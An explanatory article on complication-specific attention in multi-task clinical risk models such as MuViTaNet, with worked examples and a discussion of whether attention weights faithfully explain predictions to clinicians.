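# Complication-specific attention in multi-task clinical models, and whether its weights explain predictions to clinicians

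## Patient records, multi-task models and attention

Complication-specific attention is a machine learning technique used when one clinical model estimates a patient's risk of several complications, meaning further illnesses that may follow a disease or its treatment. For each complication, the model computes a separate set of numbers, called attention weights, over the items in the patient's record. The weights set how much each item counts in the estimate for that complication. Developers often show them to clinicians as the reasons for a prediction. For example, a screen might list type 2 diabetes and obesity, with their weights, beside an estimated risk of heart failure. Researchers disagree about whether the weights really explain the predictions. Understanding the disagreement requires some knowledge of coded records, models that share parameters between tasks, and how attention is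 calculated.

### Coded patient records

Hospitals and insurers keep track of care in codes. Diagnosis codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), in whose tenth revision E11 stands for type 2 diabetes and I50 for heart failure; other systems cover procedures and medications. Pham, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Cardiac Complication Risk Profiling for Cancer Survivors via Multi-View Multi-Task Learning*, define a visit as a hospital stay with a date and a set of codes, and a record as the sequence of a patient's visits. A record then becomes a grid with one row per visit and one column per code. A cell holds 1 if the visit includes the code and 0 if it does not. Here is the grid of an invented patient, cut down to six columns:

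| Visit | Type 2 diabetes (E11) | Obesity (E66) | Abnormal blood-pressure reading (R03) | Electrocardiogram (procedure) | Metformin (medication) | Breast cancer (C50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| September 2014 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| February 2015 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| June 2015 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is one visit, and each column is the history of one code. The patient still had diabetes in February 2015, and the 0 means only that nobody entered the code that day. Metformin is a diabetes drug, so its column contains much of the same information as the diabetes column.

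A missing value in a patient's record can also be informative, because records reflect what clinicians did as well as how the patient was. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), a model trained on pneumonia data predicted a lower risk of death for patients whose blood urea nitrogen had not been measured, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well.

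Real grids are much wider. Pham and colleagues, working from insurance claims, still had 1,188 columns after shortening diagnosis and procedure codes to their first three characters, grouping drugs by therapeutic class and dropping codes that appeared in fewer than 200 patients. Some researchers also collapse the rows. In *The Effectiveness of Multitask Learning for Phenotyping with Electronic Health Records Data*, Ding, Simpson and colleagues (2018) reduced each of 1,221,401 patients to a single row of 29,102 features, most of them marking whether a code had ever occurred. This is simple and often works, but it loses the order and spacing of visits.

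### Predicting several complications with one model

Complications of the same disease tend to share causes. In type 2 diabetes, chronically high blood glucose damages blood vessels, which can lead to kidney failure, blindness, stroke and heart attack. Modeling these complications as unrelated ignores their shared causes.

The other reason to predict the complications together is that some have few cases. Pham and colleagues had 6,787 patients who developed hypertension but only 322 who developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A neural network with more than a thousand inputs can learn little reliably from 322 positive examples, but it may also learn patterns relevant to atrial fibrillation from patients who developed heart failure or coronary artery disease.

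*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) describes the general method, multi-task learning, as training tasks in parallel on a shared representation. In its simplest form, a neural network has several outputs that all use one hidden layer. Training on any task adjusts that layer, so the other tasks can use a combination of inputs that was useful for the first. Tasks don't have to share every hidden unit, because a task's connection weights to an unhelpful unit can stay close to zero.

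One of Caruana's first applications was to rank 14,199 pneumonia patients by their risk of death, using only what a doctor knows before admission. The database also held 35 laboratory results from after admission, which were useless as inputs because a doctor deciding whether to admit someone would not yet have them. Caruana instead trained the network to predict them as extra outputs alongside the risk. Its error on the risk task fell at all five cut-offs Caruana examined, though the difference was statistically significant at only three.

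The models discussed here use one encoder for all complications. It turns the patient record into a set of vectors, called the shared patient representation. Each complication then has its own decoder, a small network that produces a probability. MuViTaNet, which Pham and colleagues built to predict six cardiac complications in breast cancer survivors, has this design.

Its forerunners were regression models for diabetes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Simultaneous Modeling of Multiple Complications for Risk Profiling in Diabetes Care*, modelled 12 complications, with between 609 and 11,151 patients for each. Every complication *k* had a logistic regression of its own:

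risk of *k* = σ(**w**ₖ · **x**), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here **x** lists the patient's 317 features and **w**ₖ holds one coefficient for each of them. Liu and colleagues linked the regressions through a prior distribution that lets coefficients correlate across complications. If kidney disease and vascular disease appear to go together in the data, evidence that a factor raises the risk of one also raises that factor's coefficient for the other. The model has no shared hidden layer, and the coefficients stay readable because a positive one raises the estimated risk and a negative one lowers it. *Early Prediction of Diabetes Complications from Electronic Health Records*, a sister paper by Liu, Li and colleagues, takes a similar multi-task approach to predicting when a complication will appear.

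Liu and colleagues measured the gain with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two patients who developed a complication had predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.4, and three who did not had 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model correctly orders five of the six pairs that include one patient from each group (it fails on 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The linked regressions averaged 0.750 over the 12 complications, about 0.09 more than separate regressions, but the AUROC varied widely between complications. For retinopathy, an eye disease, linking raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.60, which is still a poor ranking.

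AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged. It can also make a model of a rare outcome look better than it is. Suppose 100 of 100,000 patients have a condition, and a model flags 90 of them along with 5% of everyone else. Its AUROC is above 0.85, yet fewer than 2 in 100 of the flagged patients have the condition. Ding and colleagues therefore preferred the area under the precision–recall curve, which takes account of how many flagged patients have the condition.

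Ding and colleagues also found that sharing can make predictions worse. They trained networks to recognise four conditions, alone or together with 5, 10 or 20 others. The multi-task networks did better on angioedema and abdominal aneurysm, which about 0.1% of patients had, and worse on atrial fibrillation and type 2 diabetes, which about 2.9% had. Adding more tasks generally increased both the benefit and the harm. The networks were identifying existing conditions, which is easier than forecasting, so the result may not fully carry over. Still, it fits the idea that sharing makes up for scarce cases, and it gives developers a reason to check each complication separately.

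### Attention as a weighted average

An encoder typically produces one vector for each code or visit in the record, but a decoder needs a single vector of fixed size. A plain average of the vectors would meet that requirement, but it would give a vaccination the same weight as a heart attack. Attention instead uses a weighted average, with weights the model computes for each patient.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced an early form of the method for translation. Earlier networks had squeezed a whole sentence into one vector, and their output deteriorated as sentences grew longer. In the new design a small network gives each item *i* a score *s*ᵢ. A function called the softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weights combine the item vectors **h**ᵢ into one vector **c**:

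αᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

**c** = α₁**h**₁ + … + αₙ**h**ₙ

Suppose the heart-failure scores are 2 for the diabetes code, 1 for obesity and 0 for the blood-pressure reading. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The decoder therefore receives a vector that is about two-thirds diabetes vector, a quarter obesity vector and a tenth blood-pressure vector.

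Under this formula, the weights are all positive and add up to 1. They depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same three weights. Each weight also depends on the other codes in the record. If the patient had a fourth code with a score of 2, the weight on diabetes would drop from 0.665 to 0.40, although nothing about the diabetes had changed.

Attention becomes complication-specific when each complication has its own scoring network. For stroke, the same three codes might score 0, 1 and 2, which reverses their weights but leaves their vectors unchanged. The scoring networks start from random values, and training adjusts them, along with the rest of the model, in whatever way reduces prediction error. The training data doesn't include correct attention weights.

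### How the weights came to serve as explanations

People have read attention weights as importance since Bahdanau and colleagues' translation model. They plotted the weights as a grid of English words against French ones, to show which source words were "considered more important" for each word of the translation. When the model translated "European Economic Area" into French, the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", and the weights for the next words moved back through the phrase one word at a time. Anyone who reads both languages can check such a grid, but a clinician can't check weights over a patient's codes in the same way, because nobody knows in advance which codes should line up with a stroke that has not happened.

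The weights are nonetheless convenient because they come with the prediction, without extra computation, and every item has one. Because they sum to 1, they look like each item's share of the contribution to the prediction. In the survey *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021) found that attention models designed to be interpretable were routinely used on health records to predict heart failure, sepsis, deaths in intensive care and other outcomes. The best known of these models is RETAIN. The survey also cautions against interpreting the weights this way in medicine, and Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, had already disputed that interpretation for language models. Researchers still continued to use attention as an explanation. In a meta-analysis of 62 studies of explainable clinical decision support from 2018 to 2025, cited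 in the review *Intelligent Real-Time Healthcare and Biomedical Monitoring Systems*, attention was the dominant method for sequential data.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Much of the argument over whether attention weights explain predictions depends on the difference between faithfulness and plausibility, which are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's prediction depended on, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation looks to a person.

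An explanation can be faithful to a model without being plausible to clinicians, as happened in a 1990s project that Caruana and colleagues recount. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A system that learned explicit rules produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule was perfectly faithful to the system, but no doctor would have found it plausible. The pattern was real because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that recommended home treatment based on that pattern would have endangered them.

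The most accurate models in the project were multi-task neural networks, which had an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They could have corrected that fault, but they could not find others like it, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients. A higher AUROC would not have reassured them, because the asthma pattern also held among the test patients and using it improved the ranking.

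If one of those networks had come with a screen that listed old age, fast breathing and low blood pressure as its reasons, but didn't show that asthma lowered its estimates, a doctor would have recognised every item and trusted the result. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that such an explanation, plausible but unfaithful, may be the worst case when people act on it. They add that human judgement cannot detect the problem, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. A cardiologist's agreement that diabetes is a sensible reason to expect heart failure is therefore evidence only that the explanation is plausible.

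Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jin and colleagues point out that an explanation that agreed with the model on every possible input could be no simpler than the model, so any usable explanation leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task.

Suppose a screen shows that the model "attended to" diabetes when estimating the invented patient's risk of heart failure. By the definition of the softmax, this means that a vector computed from the diabetes code made up a large share of one weighted average inside the model. The clinician presumably also wants to know whether the estimate would have been different without the code, and whether the code raised or lowered it. Even a faithful account of the model could not establish a claim about the patient's body, as the asthma rule shows, so it would not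 support the inference some will make that controlling the diabetes would protect the patient's heart. Does the attention weight tell the clinician anything beyond the vector's share of the average?

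## How to build complication-specific attention

How much a clinician can learn from an attention weight depends on which vectors the model's developers include in the weighted average and what else they pass to the decoder. MuViTaNet is a useful example to follow step by step because it computes attention over both codes and visits. Pham and colleagues introduced it in 2021. *A fair and interpretable network for clinical risk prediction* (Pham, Yin and colleagues, 2022) kept its architecture and added an option for reducing differences between age groups.

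### Encoding each code's history

MuViTaNet has two encoders that process the same grid in different directions. The feature-view encoder takes the columns, such as the invented patient's diabetes column (1, 1, 0, 1). It slides a set of filters down each column. Each filter multiplies three neighbouring entries by three learned numbers and adds the results, an operation called convolution.

Suppose one filter has learned the numbers −1, 1 and 1. With a zero added at each end of the diabetes column, it produces 2, 0, 0 and 1. The 2 comes from the start of the record, where the code appears and then appears again at the next visit. The encoder keeps only the highest value, a step called max-pooling, so this filter measures whether the code was ever new and then repeated. Each code has 4*d* filters, where *d* is a size the developer chooses, and their highest values form the code's vector:

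**u**ᵢ = maxpool(convᵢ(**f**ᵢ)), where **f**ᵢ is the column of code *i*

The subscript on convᵢ means that each of the 1,188 codes has its own filters. A repeated abnormal blood-pressure reading can therefore affect the model differently from a repeated metformin prescription. The drawback is that the filters for a rare code are trained on data from few patients.

The filters also run over the sequence of visits without their dates, so the same three entries produce the same output whether the visits were a week or a year apart. Max-pooling then discards where in the record the pattern occurred. However, **u**ᵢ depends only on the column of code *i*, so a weight on it at least applies to something a clinician can name.

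### Encoding the visits

The visit-view encoder takes the rows and looks up a vector of *d* numbers for each code in a visit. It then averages these vectors into one for the visit, using its own attention, which all complications share. The scoring network receives only the code, so metformin gets the same score in every visit of every patient, and its weight varies only with the other codes entered that day.

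The encoder then joins the patient's age group and region to the visit vector and maps the result back to *d* numbers. To this it adds a time vector of the same size, which consists of sine and cosine waves of Δⱼ, the time between visit *j* and the last visit:

sin(Δⱼ / 10000^(2*m*/*d*)) and cos(Δⱼ / 10000^(2*m*/*d*)), for *m* = 0, 1, 2, …

The waves range from fast to slow, so two visits at similar distances from the last one get similar time vectors.

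The resulting vectors enter a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that processes the visits in order and updates a running summary at each one. A second GRU does the same from the last visit back to the first. Joining their summaries at visit *j* gives a vector **v**ⱼ of 2*d* numbers. This vector also contains information about the visits before and after *j*, which helps prediction but makes a weight on **v**ⱼ harder to interpret than a weight on **u**ᵢ.

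Finally, a small network transforms the last visit's vector into another of the same size, **h**\*. The forward GRU has processed the entire record by the last visit, so **h**\* can carry information about any part of the record.

### Weights for each complication

The code vectors, the visit vectors and **h**\* make up the shared patient representation. Up to this point, the computation is the same for stroke as for heart failure. For each complication *k*, MuViTaNet then has one small network that scores every code vector and another that scores every visit vector. Both have two layers with a tanh function, which makes the score a nonlinear function of the vector. The rest of the computation is short:

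βₖᵢ = softmax of the code scores for complication *k*

γₖⱼ = softmax of the visit scores for complication *k*

**a**ₖ = βₖ₁**u**₁ + βₖ₂**u**₂ + … (average over codes)

**b**ₖ = γₖ₁**v**₁ + γₖ₂**v**₂ + … (average over visits)

**o**ₖ = [**a**ₖ ; **b**ₖ ; **h**\*]

risk of *k* = decoderₖ(**o**ₖ)

The semicolons mean that the three vectors are joined end to end. The average over codes has 4*d* numbers, and the average over visits and **h**\* have 2*d* each, so **o**ₖ has 8*d*. **h**\* reaches the decoder without passing through the complication-specific attention, which will matter when the weights serve as explanations. The decoder is another two-layer network and, like the diabetes regressions, ends in the function σ.

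An invented example shows how the same code vectors can give different results for two complications, A and B. It covers only the average over codes, and each vector has two numbers.

| Code | Shared vector | Score for A | Weight for A | Score for B | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.107 |
| Diabetes | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.787 |
| Obesity | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.107 |

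For A, the first number of the average is 0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × 0 + 0.090 × 0.5 = 0.710, and the second is 0.665 × 0 + 0.245 × 1 + 0.090 × 0.5 = 0.290. The same calculation for B gives (0.160, 0.840). So A's decoder receives a vector close to the one for metformin, and B's receives one close to the one for diabetes.

Suppose both decoders compute σ(*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 2), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two numbers. The estimated risk is σ(−0.710) = 0.33 for A and σ(−0.160) = 0.46 for B. Only the attention causes this difference, because the record, shared vectors and decoder are the same for both. In MuViTaNet the decoders also differ, so two complications with the same attention weights could still have very different estimated risks.

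Anyone rebuilding the model has to decide how to handle codes that a patient never had. A column of zeros still produces a vector, because filters normally include a constant term. As published, the softmax runs over all 1,188 codes, so it would give some weight to illnesses absent from the record. Pham and colleagues later rescale the weights by the number of codes in each record, which suggests that their program excludes absent codes. The usual way to exclude a code is to set its score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly 0.

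### Training with labelled patients

Pham and colleagues took their patients from insurance claims for 2012 to 2017. The women were between 18 and 65 when first diagnosed with breast cancer, had at least six months of records and ten visits before that date, and had no earlier cardiac complication. The model uses each patient's record up to the diagnosis to predict which complications will appear in the following six months. The records average about 33 visits.

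Each complication has its own dataset, with three women who had no cardiac complication for every woman who developed the complication, so a quarter of each dataset is positive. But atrial fibrillation affected at most about 1% of the women in the cohort, so the model's raw output is far too high to show a patient as her risk without recalibration.

Training alternates between the datasets. At each step the program picks one at random, takes a batch of patients from it and adjusts the encoders together with that complication's scoring networks and decoder. The other complications' networks stay as they are. The chance of picking a dataset is proportional to the number of batches in it, and since all labelled batches contain 16 patients, larger datasets come up more often:

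| Complication | Women who developed it | Women in the dataset | Share of labelled batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 322 | 1,288 | 3% |
| Peripheral arterial disease | 340 | 1,360 | 3% |
| Stroke | 592 | 2,368 | 6% |
| Coronary artery disease | 769 | 3,076 | 8% |
| Heart failure | 1,124 | 4,496 | 11% |
| Hypertension | 6,787 | 27,148 | 68% |

Hypertension therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the labelled updates to the encoders. The smaller tasks benefit from the hypertension data if similar patterns are useful for them, but the encoders may also come to suit hypertension and work less well for the smaller tasks.

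Another way to divide training among the tasks is to rescale their gradients, the directions in which each task would change the shared parameters, to equal length, so that a task with a large loss can't dominate the encoder. *MiGHT-EHR* (2026) does this in a model that predicts death, readmission, length of stay and prescriptions. *HyperCT* (Liu, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compared random task sampling with sampling that favours rare findings, in a model of 25 findings on chest CT scans, and the AUROC changed by less than 0.5%. This is some evidence that the choice isn't critical, but MuViTaNet's data are imbalanced enough that the comparison is worth repeating on them.

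For a labelled patient, the loss is the cross-entropy, with *y* equal to 1 if she developed the complication and 0 if she did not:

loss = −[*y* log(risk) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − risk)]

If the patient did develop the complication, a predicted risk of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a predicted risk of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61. The complications' scoring networks learn from this loss alone.

### Training with the remaining patients

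Many women in the cohort developed no complication and were not chosen for any of the six datasets. Pham and colleagues put them into a seventh, which they call unlabelled even though the women's outcomes are known. They aim to use these records to improve the encoders without having the model predict anything about the women.

The seventh task has its own scoring networks, but its decoder produces two vectors for each woman instead of a risk. One comes from the average over codes, and the other comes from the average over visits joined to **h**\*. Both inputs have 4*d* numbers, so a single network can process either one. After scaling the outputs to length 1, the program computes a contrastive loss for each vector **z**, whose partner from the same woman is **z**′:

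loss = −log[exp(**z** · **z**′) / sum of exp(**z** · **y**) over all other vectors **y** in the batch]

Suppose a batch contains two women, so that **z** has one partner and two vectors from the other woman to compare with. If its dot product is 0.9 with the partner and 0.1 with each of the other two vectors, the loss is 0.64. If all three dot products are 0.1, the loss rises to 1.10. Training thus makes the two views of one woman's record more alike and different women's records easier to tell apart. Training works better with many women to compare, which may be why the batches here contain 256 patients rather than 16. The gain was small, with the average AUROC over the six complications rising from 0.810 to 0.816.

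Pham and colleagues also offer a version with a fairness penalty:

total loss = prediction loss + ω × unfairness

One of their three measures of unfairness is the mean gap between each age group's average predicted risk and the overall average, among women who did not develop a complication. If the three groups averaged 0.15, 0.20 and 0.31 and the overall average was 0.24, the gaps would be 0.09, 0.04 and 0.07, and the unfairness would be 0.067. Pham and colleagues tried values of ω from 0.001 to 10 and report that the penalty can reduce the gaps substantially with a negligible effect on accuracy. However, age is a real risk factor, so a strong penalty could also suppress differences that a clinician would want to see. In the atrial fibrillation dataset, 14% of the women under 45 had the complication, compared with 33% of those aged 55 to 64.

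### A scoring network or a single vector

MuViTaNet gives each complication a whole network for scoring codes. A simpler design gives it one learned vector **q**ₖ, called a query, and uses the dot product as the score:

score of code *i* for complication *k* = **q**ₖ · **u**ᵢ

For code vectors of 256 numbers, the query has 256 parameters, while a two-layer network with a hidden layer of the same width has about 66,000, which is a lot to learn for a complication with 322 cases.

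The network is more flexible than a query vector. In the invented example, the obesity vector lies halfway between those of metformin and diabetes, so any query must give obesity a score halfway between theirs. For complication A, the query (2, 1) would reproduce their scores of 2 and 1, but obesity would get 1.5 instead of 0, and its weight would rise from 0.090 to 0.307. Only a nonlinear scoring function can produce the scores in the table. The restriction is less severe in a real model, because the vectors have hundreds of numbers and the encoder can adjust them to suit the queries.

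Tasks can also share the nonlinear part. *MI-Hyper* (Ling, Kotp and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for pathology slides that passes every item through the same nonlinear network and then scores the result with a query of 128 numbers for each task. This looks like a sensible compromise for rare complications, since the tasks with many cases can train most of the scoring function.

A query can also include information about which diseases occur together. Jiang and Zhang (2025), in *Clinical Multi-modal Fusion with Heterogeneous Graph and Disease Correlation Learning*, predict 25 conditions in intensive care from 17 routinely recorded variables and chest X-rays. They link two conditions when at least 40% of patients with one also have the other. A graph network then mixes the vectors of linked conditions to produce the queries, so related conditions start out with related weights. The weighted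 average combines three vectors, one each for the patient's own measurements, those of similar patients and the X-rays.

When Jiang and Zhang replaced this module with general self-attention, the area under the precision–recall curve fell from 0.470 to 0.455 for patients with X-rays. This result supports the module as a whole, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from having a separate query for each condition, because the replacement also removed the information about which conditions occur together. The weights are also of limited use to a clinician. They can show that the X-rays received a large share of the attention for heart failure, but not which finding on the X-rays received it.

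*Graph-Enhanced Disease Trajectory Discovery and Temporal Endpoint Forecasting* (Zheng and Tseng, 2026) provides a more direct test of attention against a plain average, using a model for chronic lung disease, stroke, kidney disease and dementia. The method first searches the training records for common sequences of diagnoses that branch towards different diseases. For each patient and disease, the model retrieves up to 24 sequences that match the patient's record. It then uses a query for that disease to compute two sets of weights over the sequences, one for estimating risk and the other for estimating when the disease will first appear in the record.

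With attention, the average error in the predicted date was 658 days, 12 days less than with a plain average of the same sequences. Zheng and Tseng also replaced the sequences with the same number of empty items. The full model's error was only 3.5 days lower than with the empty items, and the confidence interval for that difference included zero. So part of the apparent benefit may come from knowing how many sequences match a patient, and a developer who compares attention only with a plain average could miss this.

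### Codes, visits or both

Attention over codes gives a clinician a list of named diagnoses, procedures and drugs, which is a more helpful explanation than the list of dates from attention over visits. But attention over visits preserves what happened together and when. A visit's weight can't simply be divided among its codes. MuViTaNet computes weights within visits, but they are the same for all complications, so diabetes would get the same share of a visit's weight for stroke as for atrial fibrillation.

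Using both views seems to help prediction. Without the unlabelled patients, the average AUROC was 0.810 with both, 0.794 with codes alone and 0.791 with visits alone. A developer who cares most about readable weights might accept the lower AUROC and keep only the code view. This would also remove **h**\*, which comes from the visit encoder. Pham and colleagues suggest adding encoders for clinical notes, laboratory tests and vital signs. If each had its own attention, the screen would show several lists of weights, each adding up to 1, with nothing to show how a weight in one list compares with a weight in another.

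Some multi-task models have no separate attention weights for each outcome. In *MiGHT-EHR*, each task applies a single linear formula to the same patient vector. *Predicting Cirrhotic Patients' Transition From Compensated to Decompensated Stage* models four complications of liver cirrhosis, with death as an extra task, and applies self-attention to one combined patient vector for all five outcomes. These designs are simpler to train, but they can't show a clinician how the model weighted the record differently for each complication.

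### Splitting the representation instead

The main alternative to complication-specific attention is to split the patient representation into a part that all tasks share and a part for each task. *Disentangling Shared and Task-Specific Representations from Multi-Modal Clinical Data* (Lyu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this with Orthogonal Task Decomposition, or OrthTD. OrthTD first combines a patient's tabular data, vital signs and clinical text into one vector **H**. One small layer turns **H** into a shared vector **s**, and a separate layer for each outcome *k* turns **H** into a specific vector **p**ₖ of the same size. The decoder for *k* receives both **s** and **p**ₖ.

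So far, **p**ₖ can repeat what is already in **s**. Lyu and colleagues discourage this by adding a penalty to the loss, equal to 0.1 times the average of |cos(**s**, **p**ₖ)| over the outcomes. The cosine is 1 or −1 for vectors along the same line and 0 for vectors at right angles, so the penalty pushes the shared and specific vectors towards right angles. Varying the multiplier between 0.1 and 0.3 made little difference, and larger values made training unstable.

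The data came from 12,430 patients aged 40 to 65 who had planned surgery under general anaesthesia at West China Hospital. The four outcomes were any complication within seven days, lung complications, acute kidney injury and unplanned admission to intensive care. Lyu and colleagues compared several ways of sharing on the same data and also tried OrthTD without its penalty:

| Method | How the tasks share | Average AUROC | Average area under precision–recall curve |
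|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Not at all | 0.869 | 0.345 |
| Hard sharing | One representation, separate decoders | 0.858 | 0.337 |
| Uncertainty weighting | As above, with adjusted loss weights | 0.867 | 0.356 |
| Cross-stitch networks | Learned mixtures of the tasks' features | 0.871 | 0.361 |
| Mixture of experts | Each task combines several subnetworks | 0.873 | 0.358 |
| OrthTD without penalty | Shared and specific vectors | 0.873 | 0.351 |
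| OrthTD | Shared and specific vectors at right angles | 0.875 | 0.372 |

Hard sharing did worse than separate models, consistent with Ding and colleagues' finding that sharing can harm some tasks. Splitting the representation more than made up for the loss, and the penalty improved the precision–recall figure most. But the differences between the better methods are small and come from one random split of the patients. Only 54 patients in the test set had acute kidney injury and 42 had an unplanned admission, so ranking a few patients differently could noticeably change the averages. The outcomes also overlap by definition, since a lung complication counts as a complication.

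The two vectors can be at right angles and still hold the same information, although Lyu and colleagues interpret right angles as a sign that the information differs. For example, the shared vector could be (**x**, **0**) for every patient and the specific vector (**0**, **x**), with the same numbers **x** in both. The penalty evidently helped in this experiment, but the cosine alone can't establish that the specific vector for kidney injury contains only what is particular to kidney injury.

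The more important difference for explanation is that OrthTD splits the representation after combining the whole record into **H**, so its specific vector has no weights over codes or visits to show clinicians. Lyu and colleagues didn't compare OrthTD with complication-specific attention, so their results don't show which predicts better. A developer could also combine the two methods, for example by applying OrthTD's penalty to MuViTaNet's **h**\* and its complication-specific averages, after mapping them to the same size.

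### Generating the task-specific parts

In all these designs, a new complication needs new parameters and labelled patients to train them. Other models represent each task by a vector, called a task embedding. They use a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of another network, to generate the task-specific parameters from this embedding. All tasks share the hypernetwork, and similar embeddings lead to similar parameters.

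Ji and Marttinen (2021), in *Patient Outcome and Zero-shot Diagnosis Prediction with Hypernetwork-guided Multitask Learning*, applied this to clinical notes. A language model encodes the patient's notes and also the names of the possible outcomes. With **T**ₖ for the encoded names of task *k*, the method computes

**Z**ₖ = ReLU(**T**ₖ**W**₁)**W**₂, and decoder weights for *k* = hypernetwork(**Z**ₖ)

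where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Because the decoder comes from the names, the model can produce an output even for a diagnosis that was absent from its training data. On notes from the first three days in hospital, the AUROC for diagnoses was 0.732, against 0.678 for the best competing method. For length of stay it was lower than that of a simpler network, 0.722 against 0.765, and for readmission there was almost no difference. The approach helped most where there were thousands of classes, many of them rare, and six cardiac complications are a different situation.

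Liu, Kwak and colleagues adjust the image encoder itself for each of their 25 tasks. A hypernetwork takes the task's learned embedding and produces small changes to the encoder's weights. On scans from the hospital that supplied the training data, the average AUROC was 0.781, compared with 0.760 for the best other multi-task method and 0.793 for 25 separate models. Because the encoder's weights differ by task, the tasks no longer share one patient representation, and the encoder has to process each scan again for every task.

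The pathology model of Ling and colleagues is the most similar to complication-specific attention, because its hypernetwork generates the attention query. The hypernetwork takes a written description of the task and its classes and outputs the query and the classifier's weights. The query then sets a weight for each small patch of the slide. In principle, a hospital could describe a new complication in words and obtain attention weights for it without any labelled cases.

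The accuracy is still far too low for that. On 308 tasks that the hypernetwork had not trained on, its average AUROC was 0.582, compared with 0.564 for a method that simply matches patches to text. The simpler method was clearly better at identifying tissue subtypes (0.818 against 0.723). If a model ranks patients little better than chance, its attention weights would explain very little, even if the highlighted patches looked sensible.

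Chandak, Kondas and colleagues (2026), in *EveryQuery*, dispense with separate parameters for a fixed list of tasks. Their model takes a question as part of its input, such as whether a given event will occur before discharge, and it learned from 5 million training examples with randomly generated questions. One might expect its attention over the record to change with the event in question. But for a simple question the input contains only the time window, and the event enters at the very end:

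probability = σ(**h** · **E**꜀ + bias꜀)

Here **h** is the model's output for the patient and the window, and **E**꜀ is the vector of event *c*. Because the event is not part of the input, the model can score every possible event in a single pass, but the attention weights for heart failure and stroke in the same window are identical. To get different weights, the developers would have to add the event to the input and run the model once for each complication.

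## How to tell whether sharing and attention improve prediction

Separate attention weights for each complication add parameters and sometimes extra processing, so a developer needs to know whether they make predictions more accurate. Sharing an encoder is a separate decision with its own benefits and risks. Separating the two effects requires changing one design choice while keeping the other fixed, which published experiments on complication models rarely do. MuViTaNet's combined gain is large, but it is hard to tell how much comes from sharing and how much from attention.

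### MuViTaNet's accuracy

Pham and colleagues evaluated the model with five-fold cross-validation. They split each complication's dataset into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set. In each round they set aside a tenth of the training patients to choose which version of the model to test. They compared MuViTaNet with nine other methods and also turned the seven neural networks among these into multi-task models. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the six complications, for some of them:

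| Method | Separate models | Multi-task model |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on code counts | 0.6545 | – |
| Random forest on code counts | 0.7388 | – |
| RETAIN | 0.7035 | 0.7661 |
| Bidirectional GRU | 0.7362 | 0.7873 |
| Dipole (bidirectional GRU with attention over visits) | 0.7354 | 0.7875 |
| MuViTaNet | 0.7385 | 0.8160 |

MuViTaNet had the highest AUROC for every complication. Pham and colleagues report an 11% improvement over the best previous method, but that figure fits only a comparison with separate models. The improvement over Dipole, the best multi-task alternative, is less than 4%.

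Pham and colleagues also report an adjusted p-value of 0.044 for the difference from Dipole. The evidence is weaker than this p-value suggests, because their tests compare how the models rank across the six complications and treat each complication as an independent trial. The complications are not independent, since all the patients come from one cohort and each multi-task model uses one encoder for all six.

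The benefit of multi-task training varied widely between complications:

| Complication | Women who developed it | AUROC, separate models | AUROC, multi-task | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 322 | 0.6864 | 0.8120 | 0.126 |
| Peripheral arterial disease | 340 | 0.6949 | 0.7986 | 0.104 |
| Stroke | 592 | 0.7222 | 0.7914 | 0.069 |
| Coronary artery disease | 769 | 0.7336 | 0.8070 | 0.073 |
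| Heart failure | 1,124 | 0.7641 | 0.8408 | 0.077 |
| Hypertension | 6,787 | 0.8316 | 0.8462 | 0.015 |

The two smallest datasets gained most and the largest gained least, as one would expect if sharing makes up for scarce cases. The figures for atrial fibrillation are imprecise because each test part contained only about 64 women who developed it. Across the five parts, the standard deviation of the AUROC was 0.063 for the separate model and 0.046 for the multi-task model.

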